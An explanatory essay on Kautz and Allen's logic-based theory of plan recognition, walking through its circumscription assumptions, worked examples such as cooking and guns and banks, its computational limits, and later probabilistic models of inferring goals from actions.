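# Kautz and Allen's Theory of Plan Recognition and the Inference of Goals from Actions

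## What problem did Kautz and Allen set out to solve?

Plan recognition is the task of inferring the plan or goal behind an agent's observed actions. The agent and the observer may each be a person or a program. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the task in the 1970s, when they began writing programs to follow stories, hold conversations and advise computer users, which all require some idea of what someone else is trying to do. In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen of the University of Rochester proposed a general theory of plan recognition in formal logic.

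In *Generalized Plan Recognition*, Kautz and Allen (1986) wanted a theory of what an observer may conclude when a person's actions fit more than one plan. They give the example of someone at home who picks up the car keys. An observer can predict that this person will go to the car, without knowing whether they will drive off or only put the car in the garage, because both plans include walking to the car. An observer who waited to be certain of the plan would miss this prediction, and one who assumed a single plan might be wrong about everything after the walk.

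Kautz presented a first version of the theory in a 1985 technical report, and the six-page conference paper with Allen followed in 1986. He gave the fullest accounts in his doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* (1987), which Allen supervised, and in a book chapter, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991). Later researchers treat this work as a starting point even when they reject much of it. Goldman, Geib and Miller, for example, propose a rival model in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) but credit the 1986 paper with having framed the discussion ever since.

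### Planning in reverse

A planner looks for actions that would achieve a given goal, and an observer faces the inverse problem of finding the goal behind given actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) still describes goal recognition, the narrower task of finding the goal without the plan, as an inverse problem.

A planner can deduce that certain actions will achieve a goal, but an observer can't deduce the plan from an action, because the same action can belong to many plans. Kautz concludes that plan recognition needs non-monotonic inference, in which learning more can take a conclusion away, unlike in ordinary deduction. For example, the observer of the car keys would drop the prediction on learning that the person only wanted to clear the table.

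It also matters whether the agent wants the observer to understand. In keyhole recognition, the agent doesn't know or doesn't care that anyone is watching. In intended recognition, the agent acts to make the plan clear. Kautz takes both terms from work by Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and Allen on question-answering systems. In *Beyond question answering* (1982), they observe that users of these systems expect a response to goals they have not stated.

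Conversation is the standard case of intended recognition. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, imagines someone asking a robot whether it has a watch. The robot should give the time if the questioner has just glanced at a bare wrist, but the make of its watch if the questioner is arguing with a friend about what watches robots wear. Other agents try to hide their plans, a case that Blaylock says had attracted very little research.

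Kautz and Allen chose the keyhole case and simplified it further by assuming that the agent makes no mistakes and that the observer already knows every plan the agent might have. A speaker who wants to be understood will avoid ambiguous moves, so a listener can treat an interpretation as less likely if it would leave the speaker's purpose unclear. An observer in the keyhole case can't use this evidence, because someone getting the car keys isn't trying to make their purpose clear to a bystander.

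### What was wrong with the earlier approaches?

By the mid-1980s several research groups had working plan recognisers. Kautz and Allen sort their methods into explanation, parsing and "likely" inference, and find a different fault in each.

The explanation-based programs looked for a plan that would account for what the agent did. Eugene Charniak's 1985 program, as Kautz describes it, read short stories, such as one where John goes to the store, walks down the aisle and picks up the milk. Words like "store" and "milk" prompted the program to consider a shopping trip. It then tried to prove that the events of the story would occur, and in doing so it could assume, for example, that a shopping trip was taking place and that John's walk to the store was its first step.

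When several plans would explain the observations equally well, the program has to pick one, which Kautz and Allen regard as committing too early. In the car keys example, a program that infers "driving off" goes beyond the evidence, when it could have inferred only "going to the car".

Kautz later added the more technical objection that an explanation in the strict sense should entail what it explains, and plans hardly ever do. Suppose the observer knows a plan for getting food by buying it at a supermarket, and sees the agent walk to the A&P on Franklin Street. The plan entails a trip to some supermarket, but not to that particular one, and not on foot rather than by car. To derive what was observed, the observer must be free to assume nearly anything, and then needs a way to rule out assumptions so strong that they explain the observation trivially.

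In experiments from the 1970s, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson gave people descriptions of one agent's actions, stopped at various points, and asked what the agent was up to. The subjects settled on a single hypothesis instead of listing alternatives, and revised it when it failed. Kautz's theory need not copy this early commitment, because he wanted a mathematical model of ideal performance. When details were missing, the same subjects also gave "sketchy" summaries such as "John is getting something to eat", which is fairly close to what Kautz and Allen wanted from an observer who cannot yet tell one meal from another.

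Parsing treats actions as words and plans as grammar rules. Karen Huff and Victor Lesser built a system on this principle to follow programmers at work. One of its rules described updating source code as a sequence of editing, compiling and checking results, with some steps optional. Ordinary parsing suits complete sentences whose words come in a fixed order, but Kautz and Allen object that an observer seldom sees every step of a plan or sees the steps in order. People also do two things at once, so Huff and Lesser added an operator that shuffles the steps of separate tasks together, and rules of thumb that favour as little shuffling as possible. Kautz notes that because of the shuffling and the need to reach conclusions before the sequence ended, the system could no longer use any standard parsing algorithm.

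"Likely" inference was Allen's earlier method. Allen had studied what people said at the information booth of a Toronto railway station. When a passenger asked what time the Montreal train left, the clerk would give both the time and the gate, having inferred that the passenger meant to board. To reproduce this, Allen reversed sound rules about plans. If someone wants a condition to hold, and an act requires that condition, then perhaps they want to perform the act.

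Rules like that are plausible but not logically valid, and chaining them together produces what Kautz calls "staggering numbers of possible plans". Allen's program limited the number by scoring each chain of inferences, taking points off, for example, if it included an act the agent couldn't carry out. The program relied on these scores to choose between plans, but nothing in the theory justified them or determined when to stop. Much of the thesis reads as an attempt by Kautz, who was Allen's student, to give his supervisor's system a theoretical foundation.

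Kautz and Allen therefore wanted a theory that needed no such outside help. The observer should write down what was seen, what is known about plans, and every further assumption, then believe whatever follows by ordinary deduction. If many plans fit, the observer concludes what the simplest of them have in common.

### Guns, woods and banks

Kautz and Allen represent the observer's knowledge as an event hierarchy, their version of a plan library. The hierarchy is a set of logical statements about which types of action are kinds of others and which are steps of others. Some actions, called top-level acts, are done for their own sake and not as steps of anything else. Kautz calls them End events in his 1987 and 1991 texts.

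Kautz introduces the idea with a deliberately small world. It has four top-level acts: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hiking has one step, going to the woods. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to a bank, and cashing a cheque involves only going to a bank. Eight logical statements describe all this, four to classify the top-level acts and four to list their steps. The one for the steps of hunting is

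∀x. Hunt(x) → GetGun(s1(x)) ∧ GoToWoods(s2(x))

Every hunt includes a step labelled s1, which is getting a gun, and a step labelled s2, which is going to the woods. The labels distinguish the steps but do not specify which happens first.

Now the observer sees someone get a gun. The eight statements don't imply that the person is going hunting or robbing a bank, even though nothing else in this world involves a gun. They give the steps of each plan, and the observer needs to infer a plan from one of its steps. In a world where someone gets a gun and nothing else ever happens, the statement about hunts is true by default because there are no hunts, and the other seven are true for the same reason. That world is consistent with everything the observer knows, so the observer cannot even deduce that some top-level act is taking place.

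Kautz shows that the inference still fails if the statements are strengthened so that an event is a robbery if and only if its two steps are getting a gun and going to a bank. An observer who sees one event of each kind cannot deduce a robbery, because the observer has no premise that the two are steps of the same larger event.

A cruder version fills the gap with a rule that a robbery occurs whenever someone gets a gun and someone goes to a bank. Under this rule, a hunter who cashes a cheque on the way to the woods counts as a robber. The observer must also see every step before concluding anything, which defeats the purpose if the goal is to predict the next step. There are also many kinds of act for which nobody could write down a sufficient condition.

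What licenses the natural inference is an assumption about the hierarchy itself, namely that it is complete. This is a closed-world assumption: whatever is not listed as possible does not happen. For the gun it amounts to

∀g. GetGun(g) → ∃p. [(Hunt(p) ∨ RobBank(p)) ∧ g = s1(p)]

or, in words, every getting of a gun is a step of some hunt or of some bank robbery. With that premise added, "hunting or robbing a bank" follows by ordinary deduction. The car keys work in the same way and give a firmer result. There too the observer gets only an "or" between two plans, but both plans have going to the car as a step, so the observer can deduce the walk to the car outright.

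Even with the hierarchy closed, an observer who sees someone get a gun and then go to a bank cannot rule out that the person is going hunting and also cashing a cheque. To conclude that the person is going to rob the bank, the observer must also assume that the actions belong to as few top-level acts as possible.

### Circumscription

An observer could write such assumptions by hand for each hierarchy, but the theory would then depend on outside judgement again. Kautz and Allen instead obtain them by circumscription, a logical operation that John McCarthy had devised a few years earlier. It makes a predicate true of as few things as the stated facts allow.

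Knowing only that A, B and C are blocks doesn't rule out a fourth block. McCarthy (1980) uses this example in *The Formalism of Circumscription*, where circumscribing "is a block" adds the conclusion that A, B and C are the only blocks. The inference is non-monotonic, because the conclusion no longer follows if we learn that D is a block too. If we know only that A is a block or B is a block, circumscription lets us conclude that either A is the only block or B is. The observer's conclusion, "hunting or robbing a bank", is also a disjunction.

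The formal definition is short. Write F(P) for the stated facts about a predicate P, and Q ≤ P for "everything that is Q is also P". The circumscription of P, in the form that Kautz uses, is

F(P) ∧ ∀Q. [F(Q) ∧ Q ≤ P] → P ≤ Q

The second half means that no narrower predicate fits the facts. In the example with three blocks, let Q be "is A, B or C". This Q fits the facts, and everything that is Q is a block, so the formula gives the converse, that every block is A, B or C.

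How far an observer should trust a conclusion reached like this depends on whether the description of the situation mentions everything relevant. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy (1980) discusses the puzzle of ferrying six people across a river in a small boat, and imagines a solver who proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle never said there wasn't one. Circumscription rules out the bridge. McCarthy adds that it acts as a rule of inference in puzzles, where by convention the statement mentions everything relevant, and as a rule of conjecture in life. The small world of guns and banks is a puzzle in this sense. On a real street, the person with the gun may be taking it to be repaired, in which case the observer's conclusion is false even though the deduction is valid.

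Circumscription was also hard to use in practice, because drawing conclusions from the formula requires choosing a suitable Q, and there is no general mechanical way to choose one. Kautz avoided this problem for event hierarchies by showing how to compute the needed assumptions directly from the hierarchy.

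## How does the theory deduce a plan from observed actions?

The small world of guns and banks shows why an observer needs extra assumptions, but it has no plans that are variants of one another. Kautz's main example, cooking, has many. The cook and the observer know the same cookbook. The observer hears about some or all of the cook's actions and tries to work out what the cook is making, which may be several dishes at once.

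### The cooking hierarchy

Kautz describes the cookbook with two kinds of axiom. Specialization axioms state that one type of action is a kind of another:

∀x. MakeSpaghetti(x) → MakeNoodles(x)

In words, making spaghetti is a way of making noodles. Decomposition axioms list the steps of a plan:

∀x. MakePastaDish(x) → MakeNoodles(step1(x)) ∧ MakeSauce(step2(x)) ∧ Boil(step3(x)) ∧ κ

Making a pasta dish always includes making noodles, making a sauce and boiling. The κ stands for any further conditions, which here require that one cook carries out all the steps and boils the noodles from step1 after making them. The cook must also be in the kitchen, and must be dexterous to make the pasta by hand.

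The cookbook has two kinds of top-level act, preparing a meal and washing dishes. A meal is a pasta dish or a meat dish. The pasta dishes are spaghetti marinara, spaghetti pesto and fettuccine Alfredo, and the only meat dish is chicken marinara. Noodles are spaghetti or fettuccine, and sauces are marinara, Alfredo or pesto. Each dish inherits the steps of its general type and makes them more specific. For spaghetti marinara, the noodles must be spaghetti and the sauce marinara.

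### Four assumptions

These axioms lead from a plan to its steps. To reason from steps back to plans, the observer adds four kinds of assumption.

Exhaustiveness means that the known kinds of an action are its only kinds. For sauces:

∀x. MakeSauce(x) → MakeMarinara(x) ∨ MakeAlfredo(x) ∨ MakePesto(x)

An observer who knows that the sauce is neither Alfredo nor pesto can therefore conclude that it is marinara.

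Disjointness means that two types of action never overlap unless one is a kind of the other or the cookbook lists something that is a kind of both:

∀x. ¬MakePastaDish(x) ∨ ¬MakeMeatDish(x)

The formula rules out a single dish that is both a pasta dish and a meat dish, but a cook can still make one of each at the same time. If the cookbook included meat ravioli as both, the observer would have to drop this assumption.

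Kautz calls the next kind component/use assumptions, and considers them the most important for recognition. Every action that is not top-level must be a step of some known plan:

∀x. MakeMarinara(x) → [∃y. MakeSpaghettiMarinara(y) ∧ x = step2(y)] ∨ [∃y. MakeChickenMarinara(y) ∧ x = step5(y)]

Anyone making marinara is making it for spaghetti marinara or for chicken marinara. Some actions have only one use. Boiling, for example, occurs only in pasta dishes, so an observer who sees boiling can infer that the cook is making a pasta dish.

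The observer can write down all of these before the cook does anything. The minimum cardinality assumption also depends on what the cook is seen to do. In its usual form it limits the cook to one top-level act:

∀x,y. End(x) ∧ End(y) → x = y

If x and y are both top-level acts, they are the same act.

### Noodles, then marinara

Suppose the observer learns that the cook is making either spaghetti or fettuccine, but not which. The 1986 paper uses this example with a cookbook in which the dish is fettuccine marinara. In the thesis, Kautz repeats the example with the cookbook above, in which it is spaghetti marinara. Let *a* be the observed action and *p* the plan that the observer infers from it.

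| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MakeSpaghetti(a) ∨ MakeFettuccine(a) | observation |
| 2 | MakeNoodles(a) | both are kinds of noodle-making |
| 3 | MakePastaDish(p) ∧ a = step1(p) | component/use: only pasta dishes use noodles |
| 4 | End(p) | a pasta dish is a meal, and a meal is a top-level act |
| 5 | Boil(step3(p)), at a later time than a | decomposition of a pasta dish |

The observer still doesn't know which noodles or which dish the cook is making, but can predict that the cook will boil the noodles. Kautz says a helpful observer might now fetch a pot of water, and a hostile one might shut off the water supply.

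Next the observer learns that the cook is making marinara. Call this action *b*, and the plan behind it *q*.

| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | MakeMarinara(b) | observation |
| 7 | MakeSpaghettiMarinara(q) ∨ MakeChickenMarinara(q) | component/use |
| 8 | End(q) | both dishes are meals |
| 9 | p = q | minimum cardinality, from lines 4 and 8 |
| 10 | MakePastaDish(q) | lines 3 and 9 |
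| 11 | ¬MakeMeatDish(q) | disjointness |
| 12 | ¬MakeChickenMarinara(q) | chicken marinara is a meat dish |
| 13 | MakeSpaghettiMarinara(q) | lines 7 and 12 |

Line 9 is the crucial line because without it, *p* could be spaghetti pesto and *q* chicken marinara, and the two reports would be unrelated. Line 13 also resolves the original doubt about the noodles, because spaghetti marinara requires spaghetti.

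The observer can use other knowledge in the same way. In the 1991 version of the example, the observer knows from the start that the cook won't make Alfredo sauce, perhaps because there is no cream, and then learns that the cook is making some kind of noodles. By exhaustiveness, the pasta dish is one of three, and the observer can rule out fettuccine Alfredo because it requires Alfredo sauce. Both remaining dishes use spaghetti, so the observer can deduce that the noodles are spaghetti without knowing which sauce the cook will make.

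The conditions in κ can eliminate plans too. Kautz's thesis applies them to a speaker who asks, "Can you give me the salt?" The question could be a direct request to be told whether the hearer can pass the salt, or an indirect request for the salt. Either kind of request could in principle be a step in finding something out or in obtaining something, which makes four combinations. In two of them, the goal of the request doesn't match the plan. In a third, the speaker asks in order to find out whether the hearer can pass the salt, but this plan requires that the speaker doesn't already know, and the speaker does. This leaves an indirect request made to obtain the salt. Kautz treats this as an approximation, since a full account of conversation would need a richer logic of belief and intention.

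### When one plan isn't enough

Sometimes no single top-level act can account for everything the agent does. The minimum cardinality assumption is a series of statements: there are no top-level acts, at most one, at most two, and so on. The observer adopts the strongest statement that is consistent with the observations, the hierarchy and the other assumptions, and moves to the next one when a contradiction appears.

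Kautz illustrates this with a computer user who types commands to copy the file "foo" to "bar", copy "jack" to "sprat", and delete "foo". The plan library contains two plans that involve copying. To rename a file, the user can copy it under a new name and delete the original. To modify a file, the user makes a backup copy, edits the original, and deletes the backup.

Each of these plans has only one copying step. If the user had a single plan, the two copy commands would have to be the same event, but the user typed them at different times. The observer therefore allows two plans, and the deletion of "foo" must belong with one of the copies. It can't belong with the copying of "jack", because renaming "jack" would require deleting "jack", and modifying it would require deleting the backup, "sprat". So the deletion goes with the copying of "foo". Modifying "foo" would have required deleting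 "bar", so the user must have renamed "foo" to "bar". The observer leaves open whether the user is renaming or modifying "jack". A help program could now point out that a single "move" command would have renamed "foo".

A new observation can also undo an earlier conclusion. In the thesis, Kautz tells a story about Leo, who needs cash, takes out a shotgun and goes to the bank. The rules for guns and banks imply that he is robbing it. Later that day someone sees Leo in the woods. No single plan covers the gun, the bank and the woods, so the observer must allow for two. Leo may have robbed the bank and then gone hiking or hunting, but he may also have cashed a cheque and gone hunting, so the observer can no longer conclude that he robbed the bank.

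Kautz admits that people don't read the story this way, and that they still take it to be about a robbery. He therefore proposes a variant in which the observer minimises the number of plans after each report and keeps earlier conclusions about what is happening. The order of the reports can then affect the answer, and Kautz accepts this as a plausible description of how people follow a story.

Taken literally, the assumption implies that the cook's meal is the only top-level act that ever occurs, so nobody will ever wash the dishes. Kautz avoids this by counting only the acts needed to explain the observations and allowing that others may occur. He proves that every conclusion of the form "there is an act of such a kind" still holds after this change. The observer can still conclude that the cook is making spaghetti marinara, but can no longer rule out other acts.

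### Where the assumptions come from

The 1986 paper applies circumscription twice, minimising predicates in the hierarchy so that the hierarchy supports recognition. In the 1991 chapter, Kautz applies circumscription three times and shows that the results are equivalent to the exhaustiveness, disjointness and component/use assumptions, respectively.

Kautz obtains exhaustiveness by minimising every event type that has more specific kinds, using only the specialization axioms. If an event counted as making a sauce but was not making marinara, Alfredo or pesto, we could stop counting it as making a sauce without breaking any of these axioms. A minimal interpretation therefore contains no such event.

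To make event types disjoint, he keeps the overall set of events fixed and minimises every narrower type. If an event counted as both a pasta dish and a meat dish, we could remove one label without violating the axioms, so minimisation rules out the overlap. Meat ravioli, if the cookbook included it, would be an exception because the axioms would require both labels.

For the component/use assumptions, Kautz adds the decomposition axioms and minimises everything except top-level acts. Suppose the cook boils water, but not as a step of any other act. We could delete the boiling without violating any axiom. If the boiling is a step in making a pasta dish, we can't delete it, because the decomposition axiom requires it.

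These minimisations leave only the interpretations in which every event is a top-level act or part of one. Kautz calls these covering models, where a model is an interpretation that makes all the given statements true. A world where someone makes marinara outside any top-level act is a model of the cookbook, but not a covering model. Kautz also requires that no action contain a step of its own type, so that a chain of reasoning from step to plan must reach a top-level act. He then selects the covering models with the fewest top-level acts. The observer may conclude whatever is true in all the selected models.

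One direction of the equivalences, from the circumscription to the assumptions, depends on a claim about circumscription that Kautz believed but couldn't prove. This gap matters little in practice, because Kautz proves separately in the thesis that the assumptions pick out exactly the covering models, and the observer can compute the assumptions without using circumscription.

The minimum cardinality assumption is harder to obtain because circumscription compares sets by inclusion, not by size. Suppose the top-level acts are A and B in one model and only C in another. The second model has fewer acts, but ordinary circumscription does not prefer it, because {C} is not a subset of {A, B}. The observer of the noodles and the marinara faces the same choice, between two unrelated meals and one spaghetti marinara.

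Kautz's thesis offers a way round this, using a more general form of circumscription devised by McCarthy that can compare models even when they differ on everything except the predicate being minimised. If C can swap roles with A, the second model turns into one whose only top-level act is A, and {A} is a subset of {A, B}. Kautz proves that conclusions reached by this method also follow from minimum cardinality, provided that every model of the hierarchy is infinite and at least one model that fits the observations has finitely many top-level acts. The 1991 chapter omits this result and states the assumption separately.

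### Why not just reverse the rules?

Predicate completion, a simpler method that Keith Clark introduced in 1978, takes all the rules that lead to a given conclusion and assumes that nothing else leads to it. For the cookbook, this means finding every decomposition axiom that lists an action as a step, then inferring from that action that at least one of the plans those axioms describe is being carried out.

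Making a sauce shows what goes wrong. The only axiom that lists MakeSauce by name is the one for pasta dishes, so reversing it gives

∀x. MakeSauce(x) → ∃y. MakePastaDish(y) ∧ x = step2(y)

If an observer hears that the cook is making a sauce, the correct assumption is that the sauce is either step2 of some pasta dish or step5 of some chicken marinara, because chicken marinara includes making marinara, which is a sauce. Under the reversed rule, the observer would conclude that there will be pasta, and nobody could make chicken marinara without also making a pasta dish that used the same sauce.

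To find every use of an action, the observer must therefore also look up its more specific kinds and its more general ones. This can still miss some uses. Suppose a plan for a dinner party included making a pasta dish, and the cookbook contained meat ravioli. An observer who saw the host making a meat dish would have to consider the dinner party, since the dish could be the ravioli, even though meat isn't in the plan's list of steps. Kautz's rule covers this case by having the observer look up every type that could overlap with the observed one.

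### What was new

Suppose the observer knows only that the cook is making some sauce. Kautz's observer concludes that the cook is making a pasta dish or chicken marinara, and therefore that there will be a meal. Kautz doubts that earlier programs would have considered chicken marinara, and suspects that they would have accepted the first plan they found. If the observer then learns about the noodles, he can conclude that the cook is making a pasta dish and predict boiling, even though three dishes remain possible.

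The theory also allows one action to serve two plans. A cook can make a large batch of tomato sauce and use it in two dishes, because the logic doesn't require the two sauce steps to be different events. Parsing methods have more trouble with shared actions, since an ordinary grammar assigns each word to one place in a sentence. A person can also carry out more than one plan at the same time, as the user with the two files did.

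Reports of actions also don't have to arrive in the order in which the actions happened. As in the guns and banks example, the step labels don't indicate order, and any ordering is a separate condition on the times of the steps. In the basic theory, an observer who first hears about the marinara concludes that the cook is making spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. After learning about the noodles, the observer concludes that it is spaghetti marinara.

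## What are the theory's limits?

Kautz's theory specifies which conclusions an observer may draw, but no program can compute all of them. To apply the minimum cardinality assumption, the observer must check that statements such as "there is at most one top-level act" are consistent with the observer's other beliefs. Consistency is undecidable in general, meaning no program can check it correctly for every set of logical statements. Kautz therefore designed the algorithms in the 1991 chapter to be incomplete. They can miss a contradiction and treat actions as steps of one plan when the actions logically require two.

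### The cost of computing an answer

For each observed action, Kautz's program builds an explanation graph by working upwards through the plans that could contain the action until it reaches a top-level act. The graph for making marinara has one branch through spaghetti marinara and another through chicken marinara, and the branches join again at "prepare a meal". Joining branches usually keeps the graph small, and in all of Kautz's examples it was smaller than the event hierarchy. In the worst case, however, the graph still grows exponentially with the size of the hierarchy.

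The program combines two observations by matching their graphs from the top down, on the assumption that both lead to the same top-level act. The graph for noodles contains only a pasta dish, so matching it with the graph for marinara eliminates the chicken. At worst, the work is proportional to the product of the two graphs' sizes.

The program must also determine which actions belong to the same plan. It tests each new action as part of a separate plan and as part of each plan it has already inferred. It keeps every consistent grouping, including those with more plans than necessary, because a later action may rule out the simpler ones.

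If any of the n observed actions could belong together, the algorithm generates every possible way of dividing them into groups. The number of groupings then grows faster than 2ⁿ, so Kautz's worst-case estimate of O(2ⁿ) is too low. Five actions can form 52 groupings, whereas 2⁵ is 32, and ten actions can form 115,975, whereas 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Kautz suggests controlling this growth with the stronger assumption that each new action belongs to the plan whose steps the observer saw most recently, unless that is inconsistent. The number of groupings then grows only in proportion to the number of observations. Kautz says that all earlier recognisers made some version of this assumption, but it makes the observer more likely to misread someone who alternates between two tasks.

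The program also omits some valid inferences to save time. It doesn't reason from a plan down to its steps, so it can't infer that the noodles are spaghetti when the only dishes still possible are spaghetti marinara and spaghetti pesto. It also can't handle a type with two immediate parents, such as meat ravioli.

Some of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. In *Getting Serious about Parsing Plans* (1990), Marc Vilain translated restricted versions of Kautz and Allen's theory into grammars so that known results about parsing could be applied. If the steps of each plan come in a fixed order and plans don't share steps, recognition takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observed actions. If there are abstract types of action and the steps are only partly ordered, Vilain states without proof that recognition is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions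 are quick to check.

In 1995 Lesh and Etzioni of the University of Washington accepted incompleteness in exchange for speed. Their program identifies only the agent's goal, and works from a list of goals and a list of possible actions instead of a library of plans. It begins with a graph that connects every action to every other action and to every goal. It then deletes connections that couldn't form part of a plan, such as a connection between two actions when the first does nothing to make the second possible. If an observed action no longer has any path to a goal, the program rejects that goal. For example, when someone searches the text of a file, the program rejects the goal of finding a free printer.

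Given its assumptions, this program runs in polynomial time and never rejects a goal that fits the observations, though it may fail to reject one that doesn't. Lesh and Etzioni tested it on students carrying out tasks with Unix commands. With 249 types of goal and 22 types of action, it took an average of 1.4 seconds of processor time per observed action on a workstation of the period, and it detected every inconsistency in the tests.

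The program rarely narrowed the list to one goal, however. When the students looked for a file called "core", they only changed directories and listed files, which would fit almost any search, so more than half of the goals remained at the end. When they looked for a file that contained the word "motivating" and had a name ending in ".tex", 37 goals remained, but all of them involved finding a file that contained some word. On average, the program had established this 12 actions before the students finished.

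A helper could act on what the 37 goals have in common, as Kautz and Allen's observer does in predicting the walk to the car. The program would need probabilities to determine which of the 37 was most likely, and Lesh and Etzioni suggest this as a next step.

### One robbery or two errands?

In the conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) say that Kautz and Allen's approach is limited because it is biased towards few goals and isn't probabilistic. In the small world of guns and banks, these limitations together lead the observer to prefer the explanation of one robbery to that of a hunt and a cashed cheque.

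Some invented numbers show how badly this can go. Suppose that on a given day a person has a 1 in 50 chance of going hunting, a 1 in 5 chance of cashing a cheque, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of robbing a bank. Suppose also that hunting and cashing a cheque are independent, and that anyone who has a plan is certain to carry out its steps. Then

P(hunting and cashing a cheque) = 1/50 × 1/5 = 1/250

P(robbing a bank) = 1/100,000

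Before the observer sees anything, the two innocent plans together are 400 times more likely than the robbery. Seeing the gun and the trip to the bank doesn't change this ratio of prior probabilities, because either explanation was certain to lead to both observations.

Preferring fewer plans works better when all the plans are about equally common. If each of the three plans had a 1 in 50 chance, the robbery would be 50 times more likely than the other two both happening. The minimum cardinality assumption is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for a cookbook, where no dish is thousands of times rarer than another, but a poor one for deciding whether somebody is a criminal.

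Counting plans doesn't help when competing explanations contain the same number of plans. Pynadath and Wellman, in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition* (1995), repeat an example from Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman. Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. He could be taking a trip or planning to bomb an aeroplane, and each explanation contains a single plan. Most people wouldn't think of the bomb, but an observer using Kautz's theory has no reason to prefer the trip.

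*A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) uses Bayesian inference to choose between such explanations. The observer multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability that it would produce the observed actions, and compares the results. To do this for many connected statements, the paper uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something that may be true and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes.

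Charniak and Goldman applied the method to stories. In their network for the sentence "Jack went to the liquor-store", the words are at the bottom, the things they may refer to are above them, and a possible plan to buy liquor is at the top. The word "liquor-store" makes it more probable that the story contains a liquor store, which makes the plan more probable.

Kautz discussed the Bayesian approach in the 1991 chapter and accepted that its ability to treat some plans as more likely than others was a major strength. He also pointed out that a Bayesian observer makes closed-world assumptions too, since the calculation treats the listed hypotheses as the only ones. His main reservation was practical, because a program would have to choose which plans to include in the calculation. It can calculate probabilities over a fixed list of statements, but first-order logic, the language of the event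 hierarchy, can describe infinitely many plans, with different people, objects and times. In Kautz's theory, the observer instead deduces the details of the plan.

Goldman and Charniak had proposed a solution to this problem in *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks*, a conference paper from 1990. Their program, Wimp3, reads a story one word at a time and builds only the part of the network it needs. After each addition, it recalculates the probabilities and expands only the hypotheses that are still plausible. For example, "went" can mean "died", but the grammar of the sentence about Jack rules this out, so Wimp3 never looks for explanations of his death.

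Kautz wrote that nothing in his theory contradicts the laws of probability, and that it should be possible to add quantitative measures. That is true of the event hierarchy and the list of possible plans that the observer deduces from a single action. The minimum cardinality assumption is harder to reconcile with probability. In the robbery case, it rules out the explanation that the person is a hunter with a cheque before the observer considers any probabilities, so adding numbers afterwards can't restore this more likely explanation. A probabilistic version would have to replace the assumption.

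People sometimes reason as the assumption recommends, particularly when they read. In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, a 1989 conference paper, Charniak and Goldman consider a story that mentions a killing and a rope in a closet. Readers suspect a hanging, although in real life a rope in a closet would hardly count as evidence. In the network, the difference between the story and real life depends on the prior probability that the rope in the closet is the one used in a hanging. If this prior is as high as the chance that an arbitrary object is a rope, the mention of a rope roughly doubles the probability of a hanging, and a higher prior increases it further.

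Charniak and Goldman then argue that this probability should be higher in a story because authors mention what is relevant. If an author is, say, 100 times more likely to mention an object when it has a role in a plan, then by Bayes' rule an object is 100 times more likely to have such a role once it has been mentioned. This would also explain why readers of Kautz's story about Leo still believe in the robbery after Leo turns up in the woods. The author chose to mention the shotgun and the bank, but a neighbour who happened to see Leo with a shotgun and later at a bank would have much less reason to connect them.

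The Bayesian approach had its own problems. Charniak and Goldman admitted in 1989 that they did not know how to collect statistics for the probabilities they needed, and that their program was too slow to be practical. Exact calculation in Bayesian networks is intractable in general. Pynadath and Wellman observed in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (2000) that, with long sequences of actions, the network would eventually become too large to use as observations accumulate.

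### Context and missing steps

A fixed prior for each plan is still too crude, because circumstances affect what people choose to do. In the airport example, the bombing becomes more plausible if the observer knows that Jack belongs to a terrorist organisation. Pynadath and Wellman add that circumstances matter only through the agent's beliefs. A mistaken belief that a diplomat is on the flight could influence Jack's plan, but the presence of a diplomat he doesn't know about could not. In their traffic network, a driver behind a slower car is more likely to be about to overtake.

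Goldman and colleagues, whose model dates from 1999, made a similar objection to both Kautz and Allen's theory and Charniak and Goldman's. They also argued that neither could properly use the absence of an action. In both approaches, the observer can say nothing about an action or assert that it never happens, but can't represent that it hasn't happened yet.

Their alternative models how an agent carries out plans. At the start, the agent chooses one or more goals and a method for each. An action is pending if the agent has a reason to do it and has completed any steps that must come first. The agent picks one pending action and does it. That action is then no longer pending, any actions it makes possible become pending, and the agent picks again. The observer reasons backwards from the observed sequence to the goals and choices that would have produced it. In the examples, each pending action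 is equally likely to be next.

Goldman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary space station. An operator who wants more power can open a panel and start a generator. An operator who wants more oxygen can do the same two things and then start an oxygen generator. The observer sees the operator open the panel and start the first generator, then check the temperature, then turn up the thermostat. The model gives these probabilities for the operator's goals:

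| Latest action | More power | More oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Start the first generator | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Check the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Turn up the thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The probabilities in a row can add up to more than 1 because the operator may have both goals. The probability that the operator wants oxygen halves over the last two rows, even though nothing the operator does there conflicts with that goal. Comparing two operators who both want to raise the temperature shows why. The first also wants oxygen, so two actions are pending at each of the last two choices. The chance that this operator leaves the oxygen generator alone both times is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. The second also wants power and has already finished the steps for it, so only the thermostat actions are left.

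The same model takes account of context. In one version of the example, the operator wants more power if and only if someone is preparing for a spacewalk. When the observer learns that a spacewalk is coming, the probability that the operator will begin by opening the panel next to the generator rises from 0.29 to 0.39.

The model also covers an observer who helps the agent. Suppose that action *a* could belong to either of two plans, and action *b* to only one of them. If the agent does *a* and then *b*, the observer can be certain that the agent is following the plan that contains *b*. If the observer does *b* on the agent's behalf, the probabilities of the two plans stay the same, because the observer's action is not evidence of what the agent wants. An assistant that ignored this difference would treat its own help as evidence that its guess was right.

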